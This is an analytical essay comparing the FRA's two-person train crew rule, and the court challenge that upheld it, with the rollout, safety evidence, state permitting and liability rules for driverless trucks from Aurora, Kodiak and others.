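An American freight train normally carries an engineer, who drives, and a conductor, who is in charge of the train, keeps track of its cars, talks to dispatchers and deals with breakdowns. Crews shrank from about five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s, according to the Eleventh Circuit's *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026), which upheld the two-person rule. There is good evidence that conductors do useful safety work, but almost none on whether trains with two people have fewer accidents than trains with one.

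### From Lac-Mégantic to the 2024 rule

In July 2013 an unattended oil train rolled into the Quebec town of Lac-Mégantic, derailed and exploded, killing 47 people. Its one-person crew had parked it without setting enough hand brakes. Canadian investigators found that one person could have set enough of them in a reasonable time, and could not conclude that crew size had contributed to the accident.

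That December an oil train hit a derailed grain train at Casselton, North Dakota. One train had two people on board and the other had three, so a one-person crew can't have been the cause. But crew members helped keep the fire from spreading, and one person might not have managed that.

The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the national rail safety regulator, asked a group of railways, unions and other parties to study crew size, but the group met five times and could not agree. In March 2016 the FRA proposed requiring two people on most trains, while admitting that it had no "reliable or conclusive statistical data" on whether one-person crews were more or less safe.

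The Federal Railroad Administration dropped its 2016 proposal for a two-person crew rule in 2019. *Train Crew Staffing* (2019) describes the agency's review of 17 years of accident reports. The review did not identify any accident with a one-person crew that a second person would have prevented. The agency also didn't know how many miles one-person crews had covered, so it couldn't compare accident rates. Five accidents in a million miles would be a much worse record than five in fifty million.

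The agency also intended its withdrawal to override state laws on crew size, which it believed nine states had. In 2021 another federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, struck down the withdrawal. It reasoned that the agency had in effect authorised one-person crews nationwide without data showing they were safe.

The FRA proposed a crew-size rule again in 2022 and issued the final version in April 2024. It received about 13,500 comments, and more than 98.5% of them supported a two-person rule. The comments show how strongly people felt, but they aren't a representative sample. In the 2016 round, most of the individuals who wrote in support said they were current or former train crew.

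### Two routes to a one-person crew

The Federal Railroad Administration's *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* (2024) requires at least two people to travel with the train, but they don't both have to be in the cab, so a passenger train with an engineer at the front and a conductor in the coaches complies. The rule exempts remote-controlled trains, some tourist and passenger trains, and freight trains loading at a mine or unloading at a plant.

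Most other railways that want a one-person crew must choose one of two options. Both require an alerter, a device that sounds an alarm and then stops the train if the engineer stops responding.

| | Notice | Special approval |
|---|---|---|
| Who uses it | Small and regional freight railways, for one-person operations that were at least two years old when the rule took effect, or for newer ones without the most hazardous cargo | The largest freight railways, new one-person passenger services, and smaller railways' newer operations with the most hazardous cargo |
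| What the railway must do | Notify the FRA, fit alerters, and adopt rules for communication and emergencies | The same, plus a risk assessment and annual safety reports |
| Who decides | The railway can go ahead if it meets the conditions | The FRA, after 60 days of public comment and normally within 120 days of the application |

To win special approval, a railway must show that its plan is "as safe or safer" than running the train with two people. It can offset the loss of the conductor with measures such as better equipment or staff who drive out to help. The FRA's 2022 draft required only that the plan be "consistent with railroad safety". Under that wording, a railway could have argued that one person was slightly less safe than two but still safe enough, an argument the final wording excludes.

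The Association of American Railroads, which represents the major freight railways, told the court that the test was "virtually impossible to satisfy in practice". The court found no support for this claim. But when the judges asked about it at the hearing, the Federal Railroad Administration said it expected two people to remain the general rule.

### The regulator's case

The FRA's best evidence is its description of the conductor's work. Conductors confirm signals aloud with the engineer, set switches by hand and walk back along the train to find faults. If a stopped train blocks a road, the conductor can uncouple it to let an ambulance through. A former engineer testified that when a young child on the track did not respond to the horn or bell, the conductor ran out onto the nose of the locomotive to warn the child. The engineer believed this saved the child's life.

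Norfolk Southern, one of the largest freight railways, argued that positive train control had taken over the conductor's role. This system, the American form of automatic train protection, can stop a train before a red signal and covers about 42% of the country's rail network. The FRA replied that the equipment still has outages and doesn't perform eight of the conductor's safety functions, such as uncoupling a train at a crossing.

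The accident figures are much weaker evidence. Between 2013 and 2022, accidents caused by human error rose 41%, from 0.95 to 1.34 per million train-miles. But the largest railways ran all their mainline trains with at least two people, so the rise is little evidence of how safe one-person crews are. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American rail accidents, has said that it investigated many in which both members of a two-person crew made mistakes.

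The Federal Railroad Administration acknowledged that it lacked the data to put a dollar value on the rule's benefits. It singled out one type of accident the rule could make less likely, in which an engineer collapses at the controls of a locomotive with no alerter, but said this might not have happened yet. An alerter would stop the train without a second person's help, so the example supports installing alerters more than it supports adding a conductor.

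The FRA estimated that the rule would cost $6.6 million over ten years, or about $0.9 million a year. If a conductor costs a railway $100,000 a year, that would pay for nine conductors. The estimate is so low because it leaves out the wages of conductors whom railways would otherwise have removed. The FRA excluded those wages, arguing that railways could avoid them by winning approval for one-person crews.

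The FRA also used its low cost estimate to answer another objection. Industry groups had warned that higher rail costs would push freight onto trucks, which they said were less safe than trains. The agency replied that the rule cost too little to have this effect. If approvals are rare, the real cost will be much higher and this reply will be less convincing.

### What the rule means for automated trains

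The FRA said that it was not regulating automated trains. It dropped a plan to require special approval for automated operations, because railways whose technology didn't comply with existing safety rules would need other permissions anyway. But a railway that wanted to run trains with nobody on board would also need a waiver from the two-person rule.

In 2019 the agency argued that a crew-size rule would hold back automation. In 2024 it said that such a rule need not do so and could help ensure that new technology was safe. It also pointed out that no American railway had tried to introduce a driverless system like the one in Western Australia. It described that system as covering about 62 miles (100 km) of track, but that was the length of Rio Tinto's first crewless trial in 2017. The network that followed covered 1,700 km.

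### Does European experience settle the question?

European freight trains commonly run with only a driver. A study that the Association of American Railroads commissioned from the consultancy Oliver Wyman compared European and American railways and concluded that crew size was not the defining factor in safety. It attributed low accident rates to investments in infrastructure and technology, which American railways were also making.

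The FRA objected that European and American trains are too different to compare. European freight trains average 40 wagons, while some American trains are nearly three miles long. Walking the length of an average European train takes perhaps ten minutes, but walking three miles takes about an hour. An engineer working alone would have to leave the cab empty to make that walk.

European regulators also set conditions for one-person trains. The driver must have a device similar to an alerter, and in Germany a second person must join the train if the device fails. Dispatchers must be able to control signals and switches remotely. Many American railways lack this kind of central control, so a lone engineer might have to climb down to set a switch.

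The objection about train length is good. The European conditions are a weaker argument for requiring two people, because large American railways could meet them on many of their lines. European experience suggests that one person can run a freight train safely with the right equipment, but it can't show whether a second person would make the same train safer.

The industry also had an American example in the Indiana Rail Road, a regional company that has run some trains with one person since 1997. The FRA considered the company's 500-mile network too simple to represent the largest railways. A risk assessment that the AAR submitted found almost no difference in accident rates between one- and two-person crews on lines with positive train control, but the assessment states that it did not cover all causes of accidents.

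### What the court decided

Six railways and two trade associations, including the AAR, asked the courts to overturn the rule. On 11 August 2026 the Eleventh Circuit rejected their case by two votes to one. The judges only had to decide whether the FRA had considered the relevant issues and explained its decision reasonably, not whether two people are safer than one. That test strongly favours the agency.

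The majority held that the FRA could rely on research into crews' work, testimony and its own expertise without statistical proof. Citing an earlier ruling, the majority wrote that an agency need not wait for a disaster before acting to prevent one. Serious rail accidents are rare, and waiting for enough of them to provide such proof would defeat the purpose of prevention.

The AAR and the railways on its side didn't argue in their opening brief that the rule as a whole was an unreasonable use of the agency's powers. The court said that their reply brief was too late to raise this argument, and that it would have failed anyway.

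Judge Elizabeth Branch dissented and would have struck the rule down for two reasons. The first was that the FRA had reversed its position on largely the same evidence. It relied again on research reports that it had found insufficient in 2019. It also cited longer trains and new technology as changes since then, but its data on train length ended in 2017 and its main technology report was from 2009. It had more recent accident figures but did not connect them to crew size.

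Her second reason was that the FRA had left out the cost of labour, which it had counted in 2016. The majority replied that, after exceptions, labour had made up only about $2 million of the $27.7 million estimate that year. It also thought the predicted labour costs were uncertain, partly because railways might win special approval, as the legal blog Notice & Comment explains.

The majority held that the 2019 decision no longer counted as agency policy once a court had struck it down, so the FRA didn't need to justify its change of position in more detail. That may be right in law, but it doesn't make the evidence any stronger, and Branch's criticism of the evidence is largely convincing. She concluded only that the FRA had failed to justify its rule, not that one-person crews are as safe as two-person crews.

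Party politics doesn't explain the outcome well. Donald Trump's administration defended the rule in court, and the Brotherhood of Locomotive Engineers and Trainmen, a labour union, thanked it for doing so. But Democratic presidents appointed both judges in the majority and Trump appointed Branch, according to *Eleventh Circuit Upholds “Full Crew” Railroad Regulation, 2-1* by the National Taxpayers Union, whose research foundation had filed a brief supporting the railways.

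### Who has to prove that a train is safe?

The FRA had no reliable comparison of one- and two-person crews in 2019 or in 2024, but it changed who had to prove their case. In 2019 it let railways remove the conductor unless someone showed that this was dangerous, whereas since 2024 it has required large railways to keep the conductor unless they can show that running without one is at least as safe. When nobody can prove either claim, the number of people on the train depends on which side has to provide the proof.

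Accident records alone would rarely show whether removing the conductor makes trains less safe. A railway that runs a million train-miles a year and has human-error accidents at the 2022 rate would expect about 13 in ten years. If removing the conductor made them 20% more common, it would expect about 16, and a difference of three could easily be due to chance. Disasters like Lac-Mégantic are so rare that a single railway could run for decades without learning whether they had become more likely.

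There are good reasons to put the burden on the railway. It knows its own operations best and saves money if it removes the conductor, while people living beside the track share the risk. Wrongly removing a conductor could also kill people, which is worse than paying for one who isn't needed. Under Western Australia's mining code, driverless trucks should similarly be at least as safe as a staffed operation.

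However, this approach may preserve a job that adds little safety on some lines, and it makes evidence harder to collect because fewer trains will run with one person. Railways could still gather evidence by testing the conductor's replacement while the conductor is on board. Union Pacific planned to have employees in road vehicles drive out to trains that needed help, and to keep a conductor on each train during the first phase. If the railway recorded every time the conductor caught an error or did something the road-based employee could not, it would learn much more than from accidents alone.

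The FRA will also collect annual safety reports from railways that get special approval. But smaller railways that have used one-person crews for years don't have to file these reports, even though they have the most experience with them.

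## Where may trucks drive on public roads with nobody on board?

American law treats uncrewed trucks very differently from uncrewed trains. No federal rule requires a truck to carry anyone, and the states make most of the decisions. In Texas, trucks with nobody on board carry freight on Interstate 45 between Dallas and Houston. California so far allows only tests, with a safety driver behind the wheel.

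### Routes, weather and customers' gates

Aurora opens its network one route at a time. Its first software release covered Dallas to Houston, the second added night driving and the third added El Paso. A fourth, in February 2026, extended the service to Phoenix and tripled the network to ten routes, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora Expands Driverless Network for Runs to Phoenix* (2026). The article names only five pairs of cities, so Aurora seems to count each direction as its own route, which makes sense because the two sides of a highway have different ramps, merges and roadworks.

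Testing a driverless truck for a new route now takes much longer than mapping the route. Aurora says its software can build a detailed map after a person has driven the route once (Overdrive, *Aurora adds 1K-mile 'driverless' lane*, 2026). The company must then test whether the truck can handle the situations it will encounter there.

Weather has been a bigger limit than geography. Overdrive reported that fog, rain and strong wind kept Aurora's fleet off the road about 40% of the time in 2025. A haulier that has promised a supermarket a delivery every morning can't use such a truck unless it keeps a driver and a second truck in reserve. Aurora planned to finish testing in rain and heavy wind by January 2026, according to FreightWaves' *Aurora expands driverless routes to El Paso*, and it says the February release can handle these conditions. It has not said how often weather still keeps its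 trucks off the road.

A truck that can drive between two terminals with nobody on board may still need a driver to reach a customer's yard, which may have an unmarked entrance, a guard who waves trucks through and people walking between trailers. In February, Aurora still put a safety driver in trucks that went directly to customers' sites, including on one route from Dallas to Laredo and another to a sand mine in West Texas.

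The software also takes over only the driving. People still couple the trailer, secure the load, refuel and inspect the truck before it leaves.

Removing the driver saves the most time on long routes. Federal rules let a truck driver drive for 11 hours and then require 10 hours off. Fort Worth to Phoenix is about 1,000 miles, or more than 15 hours at 65 mph, so a driver working alone needs over 25 hours. Aurora says its trucks will cut transit times in half. These figures put the saving closer to 40%, though counting the driver's meal breaks would raise it. A driver can get from Dallas to Houston in one shift, so removing the driver saves no time on that route. Rio Tinto's railway also saved time, because its trains no longer stopped to change drivers.

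### How does an empty truck stop safely?

To reach a minimal risk condition, a truck with nobody on board first has to detect that something is wrong. Its computers compare readings from different sensors and check that the brakes and steering respond as they should. The software then has to select a place to stop. If a camera is dirty, the truck may be able to continue to the next exit. If a brake circuit is failing, it should pull onto the shoulder, and if it can no longer steer, it may have to stop in its lane. After stopping, it switches on its hazard lights and alerts the company's staff.

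A truck that slows steadily from 105 km/h to a stop on the shoulder in 30 seconds travels about 440 metres. It needs working steering, brakes, power and sensors for that whole distance, even if one of them has just failed, so driverless trucks need duplicates of these systems. Roush, an engineering company, installs the duplicates on Aurora's newest trucks, according to Lockridge (2026) in *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight*.

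The truck is still in danger on the shoulder, because a drowsy motorist may drift into it. Someone from the company has to travel to it, perhaps from a terminal two hours away, and repair it or drive it away.

### From the first launch to an empty cab

Aurora launched its service on 27 April 2025 with nobody in the driver's seat. On trips where bad weather was likely, an observer rode in the back of the cab, according to Axios' *Aurora's driverless trucks have a human observer behind the wheel again*. If the truck pulled over because of rain, the observer could switch it to manual driving and finish the trip.

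This arrangement lasted less than three weeks. On 16 May, Aurora's chief executive announced in *Updating Our Driverless Operations* (Urmson, 2025) that observers would move to the front seat because PACCAR was concerned about prototype parts. He wrote that Aurora was confident the truck didn't need anyone there. The company's safety case covered nearly 10,000 requirements and 2.7 million tests.

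Urmson said the observer would not operate the vehicle and the software would remain responsible for all driving, including pulling over. But an observer who never touches the controls can do nothing about a faulty part, so PACCAR must either have expected the observer to step in during an emergency or wanted someone there for another reason, such as its reputation. PACCAR declined to comment to Axios.

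There were already signs of disagreement. The Peterbilt logo was missing from the truck in Aurora's launch photographs, and a report by Bleecker Street Research two days before the announcement suggested that Aurora and PACCAR differed over the timing. Bleecker is a short seller, which profits when a company's share price falls, so it had a reason to exaggerate the disagreement. Volvo, Aurora's other manufacturing partner at the time, told Axios that it would remove the safety driver only when it had "thoroughly evaluated all factors".

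No regulator had asked for the observer. Aurora owned the trucks and could perhaps have refused, but it planned to eventually earn its money from trucks that manufacturers like PACCAR would build and sell. PACCAR, as a supplier, therefore had more influence than the state of Texas over who sat in the cab.

The observers also raised the legal question of whether limits on driving hours applied to them. John Sova of the Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance, an association of roadside inspectors, told Overdrive that the limits apply to safety drivers but not to observers. Aurora said that its observers are exempt from the limits but count as on duty, and that they get lunch and toilet breaks. A person in the same seat can therefore have different legal duties depending on what the company expects the software to do. If the truck stops for the observer's breaks, it also loses part of the advantage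 of being driverless.

Aurora's driverless fleet stayed small. It had five trucks in regular service in late 2025, according to Trucking Dive, and ten that December. Aurora cut the number in early 2026 to free up trucks for testing new routes and to prepare for its next set of hardware. It lost $816 million in 2025 on revenue of $3 million.

In July 2026 Aurora began running trucks made by International between Dallas and Houston, with new hardware and nobody behind the wheel. Lockridge reported that the company designed this hardware to last a million miles and to cost at least 50% less than the previous set. Aurora plans to use the new trucks on the rest of its network.

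By October, driverless trucks were part of ordinary traffic on the interstate. *The Most Polite Trucker in America Is a Driverless 18-Wheeler* (Fung, 2026) describes one Aurora truck letting several cars merge from a ramp and another changing lanes to leave room for a truck on the shoulder. The trucks can't sound their horns on their own, which would be a serious defect on a train. A truck can usually brake or change lanes instead, but neither helps much when a car starts to drift into the side of its trailer.

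### Kodiak in the oilfields and on the highway

Kodiak removed its drivers earlier than Aurora, but in a much easier place to drive. Since December 2024 its system has driven trucks with empty cabs for Atlas Energy Solutions, which supplies sand to oil wells in the Permian Basin of West Texas and New Mexico. The trucks mostly use private roads across the oilfields.

By the end of September 2026, 37 of these trucks had completed about 58,000 hours of paid driverless work, according to CFi.CN's *Kodiak安全报告更新 2026推IKEA无人高速货运* (2026). Three months earlier, 35 trucks had passed 40,000 hours. The increase works out to at most about five and a half paid hours per truck per day. The trucks don't seem to be working around the clock, though waiting to load or unload may not count as paid time.

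CFi.CN describes the oilfield fleet as low-speed. A truck at 40 km/h needs about one-seventh of the distance to stop that it needs at 105 km/h on the same surface, so it can recognise an obstacle from much closer and still stop in time. As at a mine, few outsiders use the roads, and a truck that stops because its software can't interpret a situation mainly delays its own customer.

Kodiak uses the same basic software in the oilfield and on the highway but prepares a separate safety case for each, according to Kodiak AI (2026). The oilfield case can support parts of the highway case, such as the argument that the truck detects its own faults, but it can't show how the truck handles a car cutting in at 110 km/h.

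Kodiak chose Interstate 45, the same road as Aurora, for its first driverless highway service. It has carried freight between Dallas and Houston with safety drivers on board since 2019 and has covered over 3.5 million miles there under automated control, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026). In August it began daily runs with the hardware and software it intends to use without a driver. It also tests trucks with nobody on board on closed tracks, where it can stage events too dangerous or too rare to test on a public road.

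In September, Kodiak said its trucks had been completing the 219-mile trip, including the city streets at each end, without the observer taking control. It didn't say how many trips they had made. Even if a truck completed 100 trips in a row without help, the true rate could plausibly be as high as one intervention in 33 trips, or about one a month for a truck making one trip a day.

Kodiak says its highway safety case went from 84% complete in February to 93% in August, and CFi.CN gives 99% for the end of October. Heavy Duty Trucking points out that this is Kodiak's own measure, not an independent rating. The percentage doesn't show which claims are missing. If the last 1% concerns what happens when the steering fails, the truck isn't nearly ready. Kodiak says it will launch only when the whole case is complete.

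In November, Kodiak AI told investors that it was on track to remove the person from the cab by the end of the year, according to Wallace (2026), in *Kodiak AI Q3 Earnings Call Highlights*. It plans to carry its first driverless highway loads for IKEA. On 1 December, Fisher (2026), in *Inside Kodiak AI’s push toward driverless long-haul freight*, still described the highway launch as approaching.

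The table shows who rides in the two companies' trucks.

| Trucks | Where they run | Who is on board |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora's International trucks | Public highways in Texas, starting with Dallas–Houston | Nobody, since July 2026 |
| Aurora's PACCAR trucks | Aurora's highway routes | An observer, since May 2025 |
| Aurora's trucks on new routes to customers' sites | Public roads in Texas and Arizona | A safety driver, as of February 2026 |
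| Kodiak's oilfield trucks | Mostly private roads in the Permian Basin | Nobody, since December 2024 |
| Kodiak's long-haul trucks | Dallas–Houston | An observer, with removal planned by the end of 2026 |
| Both companies' Californian test trucks | Public roads | A safety driver |

In July 2026, when Aurora had only a handful of its new trucks on the road, most of the trucks that the two companies ran with nobody on board were in the oilfields.

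### What can 440,000 miles show about fatal crashes?

Aurora's trucks had driven over 6,000 driverless miles by mid-May 2025, 250,000 by January 2026 and nearly 440,000 by the end of June. At the January-to-June rate of about 38,000 miles a month, the total would have reached roughly 630,000 by early December. The new trucks have probably raised it above that.

A person sat in the driver's seat for almost all of the miles up to June. Only about the first 6,000 miles, roughly 1.4% of the total, came before PACCAR's request, and an observer was in the back for some of those. The mileage is still evidence about the software, which was doing the driving, but it is much weaker evidence about how an empty truck performs after something goes wrong.

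Even if the cab had been empty for every mile, 440,000 miles would be far too few to show whether the trucks cause fewer deaths than trucks with human drivers. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration counted 5,472 deaths in crashes involving large trucks in 2023. Large trucks drove roughly 330 billion miles that year, so there were about 1.7 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, trucks with human drivers would average 0.007 deaths over 440,000 miles, and would have a better than 99% chance of covering the distance without a death.

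After *n* miles without a fatal crash, one can be 95% confident that the true rate of fatal crashes is below about 3/*n* per mile. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If fatal crashes happen at an average rate of *p* per mile, the chance of having none in *n* miles is *e*^(−*pn*), which falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3.

The table shows the rule's results for several distances. Each death is counted as a separate crash, which slightly overstates the national rate of fatal crashes.

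| Miles without a fatal crash | Highest plausible rate per 100 million miles | Compared with the national rate |
|---|---|---|
| 440,000 | 680 | About 400 times |
| 1 million | 300 | About 180 times |
| 20 million | 15 | About 9 times |
| 180 million | 1.7 | Equal |

A clean record over 440,000 miles could therefore come from trucks that are much safer or much more dangerous than human drivers. Trucks 50 times as deadly as the average would have about a 70% chance of driving that far without a death.

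Driving 180 million miles would wear out 180 trucks that each last a million miles. If Aurora had 200 trucks that each drove 200,000 miles a year, it would take four and a half years. The fleet would also have to avoid every fatal crash, including those that other motorists caused, because the national figure includes them. Aurora's own safety claim covers only collisions "attributed" to its system, of which it had recorded none by January 2026.

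Less serious crashes provide evidence sooner. American police record about half a million crashes involving large trucks each year, or roughly 1.5 per million truck-miles. Two million miles without such a crash would be good evidence that Aurora's trucks crash less often than average. But the average is a lenient standard because it includes driving on city streets and in bad weather. Interstate 45 between Dallas and Houston is flat and mostly straight, and Aurora's trucks avoided the worst weather for most of this period.

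The rule of three also assumes that the trucks stay the same. Aurora issued four software releases in its first ten months and then changed the truck and the hardware. Miles from 2025 are little evidence of how the 2026 trucks handle rain, because the earlier trucks didn't drive in it. If the company restarts its count after every major change, it may never collect enough miles on one version, but otherwise it is averaging over several different systems.

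Mileage alone therefore can't justify removing the driver. The decision has to rest mainly on the safety case, which includes simulations, track tests and analysis of failures. Outsiders mostly have to trust the company's description of that case.

### Permission in Texas

Aurora didn't need a permit to launch its driverless trucks in Texas in April 2025. Under a 2017 state law, a vehicle may drive itself with nobody on board if it can obey traffic laws, meets federal vehicle standards, and has insurance and a data recorder. The law also stops cities from adding their own rules, so Dallas couldn't have banned the trucks from its streets.

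The legislature tightened the rules in 2025 with Senate Bill 2807. Companies that use driverless vehicles commercially now need authorisation from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. They must certify, among other things, that a vehicle can reach a minimal risk condition if its system fails, and they must tell the emergency services how to deal with the vehicle. The department can suspend or withdraw authorisation if the vehicles endanger the public.

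The new law lets Texas stop a company, but it initially relies on the company's own statement. The federal crew rule for trains instead requires a large railway to convince the regulator before it removes a crew member. Neither approach solves the problem of missing evidence. Texas will accumulate driverless miles much faster, but other road users will bear the risk in the meantime.

### A federal rule that assumes a driver

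When a truck breaks down on a highway, section 392.22 of the federal safety regulations requires the driver to put out warning devices within ten minutes. On a divided highway, the driver must place three of them, usually reflective triangles, about 10, 100 and 200 feet behind the truck. A truck with nobody on board has no one to do this. To comply on a 1,000-mile route, the company would need staff within ten minutes of every point along it.

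Aurora and Waymo, which was then also developing trucks, asked in 2023 to use flashing beacons on the cab instead of triangles. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates trucking companies, refused in December 2024 because it was not convinced that beacons would be as safe. Aurora sued. In October 2025, under a new presidential administration, the agency gave Aurora a temporary waiver to use the beacons.

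Whether a triangle or a beacon warns drivers better probably depends on the road. A triangle 200 feet back gives a motorist at 105 km/h about two more seconds of warning than the truck itself, and it helps most when the truck has stopped just past a bend or the top of a hill, where a beacon on the cab may be out of sight. But a bright beacon is easier to see on a straight road at night, starts flashing at once, and doesn't require anyone to walk along the shoulder to set it up. A waiver that applied only on straight, level stretches would have fitted the evidence better.

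The rule is a small example of how an old regulation can unintentionally block driverless operation. The people who wrote it assumed there would be a driver, as did the designers of Europe's train control system.

### California and the Teamsters' suit

Until 28 April 2026, California banned companies from testing autonomous vehicles weighing more than 10,000 pounds on its roads. Aurora and Kodiak got the first permits in August. Popa reports that a safety driver must stay behind the wheel, and that the companies can't test on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less unless the trucks are taking a direct route between destinations. This keeps them off most residential streets. Kodiak began with a handful of trucks, mostly around its office in Mountain View.

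California approves driverless vehicles in stages. A company tests with a driver, then applies to test without one, and needs another permit before it can offer a commercial service. Kodiak AI (2026) announced in August that it had received the permit for testing with a driver. A truck from Phoenix with nobody on board therefore can't yet continue to Los Angeles, although the road is much the same on both sides of the state line.

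Teamsters California, which represents truck drivers, sued in Alameda Superior Court on 5 August to repeal the new regulations. The union argues that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles avoided its duty to study and publish the economic effects of driverless heavy trucks and didn't properly weigh the risk to other road users.

Most of this argument is about procedure, so the union can win without proving that the trucks are dangerous. The railways' case against the two-person crew rule was similar, but in that case the industry attacked the regulator for being too strict. If the Teamsters win, the department could probably carry out the missing study and adopt similar rules again. The delay would still matter to companies that lose hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and a published estimate of lost driving jobs might make the rules harder to defend politically.

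### Services in Europe and China

Unlike Aurora's trucks, the driverless electric trucks of the Swedish company Einride have no cab. They carry goods on short, fixed routes, including some on public roads in Sweden, while remote operators supervise. A truck without a cab can't carry an observer as a backup, so Einride has kept speeds low and routes simple.

Einride (2026) reported contracts worth $167 million a year in November, up from $95 million at the end of June. The total doesn't show how much of the business is driverless, because it also includes electric trucks with ordinary drivers.

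In China, small driverless vans already deliver parcels at low speed in many cities. Heavy trucks are harder to run without a driver. Companies such as Pony.ai have tested convoys in which a driver in the first truck leads several automated ones. The lead driver can respond to roadworks or an accident for the whole convoy, so four trucks might need one driver instead of four. Under the definition used for metros and mines, the trucks behind would count as fully autonomous only if safety didn't depend on the lead driver.

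## Who pays when a vehicle with nobody on board causes harm?

When a truck driver carelessly hits a car, the injured motorist can claim from the driver's employer, because employers are normally liable for their staff's mistakes at work. If nobody is in the cab, there may be no careless employee, and the motorist then has to find another reason why a company should pay. People hurt at a mine or on a metro rarely have this problem.

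### The same fault in four places

Suppose a software fault makes a driverless vehicle brake too late, and someone suffers a leg injury that doctors assess as a 10% permanent impairment of the whole person. The table shows how the claim would work in four settings.

| Injured person | Who may have to pay | Who insures the loss | What the injured person must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine employee, Western Australia | The employer | The employer's workers' compensation insurer | The injury came from the job |
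| Metro passenger, Germany | The metro operator | The operator's liability insurer, or the operator itself | The injury came from running the railway |
| Motorist at a level crossing, Western Australia | The railway company | The railway's liability insurer, or the railway itself | The company was careless, and this caused the injury |
| Motorist hit by a truck, Texas | The trucking company, truck maker, software developer or another driver | Each one's own insurer | One of them was careless, or the truck or its software was defective |

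The mine employee has the easiest claim. As the law firm Chamberlains explains, Western Australian employers must have workers' compensation insurance, which covers injuries at work, and the employee doesn't have to show that the employer was at fault. Under the state's *Workers Compensation and Injury Management Act 2023*, the insurer has 14 days to accept the claim, reject it or give notice that it needs longer. If it does none of these, the employer automatically becomes liable. Even serious misconduct by the employee doesn't rule out compensation if the injury has serious and permanent effects.

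In exchange, the employee usually gets less money. Payments for medical expenses normally stop at A$158,692, according to Foyle Legal, another law firm. To get full damages, the employee has to sue the employer for negligence, which means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. WorkCover WA's *Common Law* (2024) explains that this requires a permanent impairment of at least 15%, and that damages are limited for impairments between 15% and 25%.

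Other companies don't have this protection. Foyle Legal notes that an injured worker can sue a negligent outside company, such as the truck's manufacturer, whatever the degree of impairment. This right might not help much after a collision like the one with the water cart at Jimblebar, which WorkSafe WA traced mainly to how the mine had planned and marked its roads. But if a contractor employed the cart's driver, the mine owner might itself be an outside company.

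The metro passenger also has an obvious company to claim from. Under a German law from 1871, a railway's operator must pay for injuries that arise from running it, up to a limit per person, unless an extraordinary outside event was the cause. This is strict liability, so the passenger doesn't have to prove negligence. A passenger on Nuremberg's driverless U3 line therefore has much the same claim as one on the U1, which has drivers. If faulty software caused the injury, the operator can then try to recover the money from the company that supplied it. In countries without such a rule, the passenger may have to prove negligence but still usually deals with one operator.

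A motorist whose car stalls on one of Rio Tinto's public level crossings and is hit by a train would normally have to prove negligence. The train often couldn't stop in time even with a driver, so the case would probably depend on the crossing's equipment. The motorist would have a strong claim if the car had been there for two minutes and the laser detector missed it, but a weak one if they had driven around the barrier ten seconds before the train arrived. Rio Tinto runs the trains, the track and the control centre, so there are few other companies to blame, though a public authority may be responsible for the road. Rio Tinto also holds most of the recordings that would show what happened.

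### Why is the highway claim harder?

The motorist in Texas has more companies to sue and a harder case against each of them. The trucking company may have been careless if it sent the truck out in fog that the truck's software couldn't handle, or neglected the brakes. If the company took proper care and the software still braked too late, the motorist must rely on *product liability*, the rules that make manufacturers pay for harm from defective products.

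American courts generally don't require proof of carelessness when a single item leaves the factory with a flaw, such as a cracked brake disc. A faulty design is harder to prove. In Texas, the injured person must normally show that a safer alternative design was available. For a driverless truck, that could mean showing that different software would have recognised the car sooner. Courts have also disagreed about whether software counts as a product. If the motorist's losses are $60,000 and an expert analysis of the software costs $200,000, a design claim isn't worth pursuing. A company may still settle quickly when its truck has plainly run into the back of a car.

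Working out who pays gets more complicated when several parties are at fault. Suppose a car cuts in front of a driverless truck, which brakes too late, swerves and hits a second car. The motorist in the second car loses $1 million. A jury puts 40% of the blame on the driver who cut in, 40% on the software developer and 20% on the trucking company.

Under Texas law, a defendant normally pays only its own share unless it bears more than half the responsibility. The two companies would therefore pay $600,000 between them. The driver who cut in would owe $400,000 but might have only the state's minimum insurance, which covers up to $30,000 per injured person. The motorist could end up with $630,000, plus anything their own insurance pays.

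This division is still partly hypothetical. Aurora develops the software for its driverless trucks and has also owned the trucks, so a motorist seeking compensation has fewer companies to claim against. The division will matter more once trucking companies buy driverless trucks from manufacturers and run them, as Aurora plans.

### Why can a mine price the risk more easily?

A mine owner that also employs the workforce pays for most of the consequences of a collision, including repairs and lost production, and keeps the savings from automation. If it lowers the trucks' speed limit from 40 to 30 km/h, it can compare the ore it loses with the collisions it avoids. It knows how many people work near the trucks, and workers' compensation limits what most of them can claim. Because of that limit, an employee left with a 10% impairment bears part of the loss.

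On a highway, the trucking company saves the driver's wages but may not be able to change the software, and the developer may not control how well the truck is maintained. They can divide the cost of collisions by contract, for example by having the developer promise to pay for any that its software causes. But they would still need to agree on a price for that promise, which is hard to set from a short safety record.

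An insurer can't work out the cost of fatal crashes from Aurora's 440,000 miles, so it has to rely on tests, the developer's safety case and claims for less serious crashes. If every death cost the insurer $5 million, the national average of about 1.7 deaths per 100 million truck-miles would come to roughly 8.5 cents a mile. Even with no fatal crash, 440,000 miles can't rule out a rate 400 times higher, which would cost $34 a mile. The true cost is probably far lower, and could be less than 8.5 cents.

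### Who is the operator of an empty truck?

Many traffic laws impose duties on a vehicle's driver or operator, so American states have had to decide who that is when nobody is on board. In 2017 Texas chose the owner of the automated driving system, but only for deciding whether the vehicle had complied with traffic law. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807*, passed in 2025, instead makes the system the operator whenever it is engaged. Any traffic ticket goes to the company that holds the state's authorisation, or to the vehicle's owner if the vehicle doesn't need authorisation.

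Florida also treats the driving system as the operator. California's vehicle code instead defines the operator as the person in the driver's seat or, if the seat is empty, whoever causes the technology to engage. A police handout from Texas's motor vehicle department (TxDMV) uses almost the same definition as California, even though the Texas statute treats the system as the operator.

The Texas rules on driverless vehicles cover tickets, authorisation and insurance, but leave the question of who compensates an injured motorist to the ordinary law of negligence and product liability. The definition of "operator" may still matter indirectly, because a breach of traffic law can help to prove negligence. A motorist's lawyer could argue that the company that got the ticket should also be liable for the crash. The company could reply that the legislature named the software, not the company, as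 the operator.

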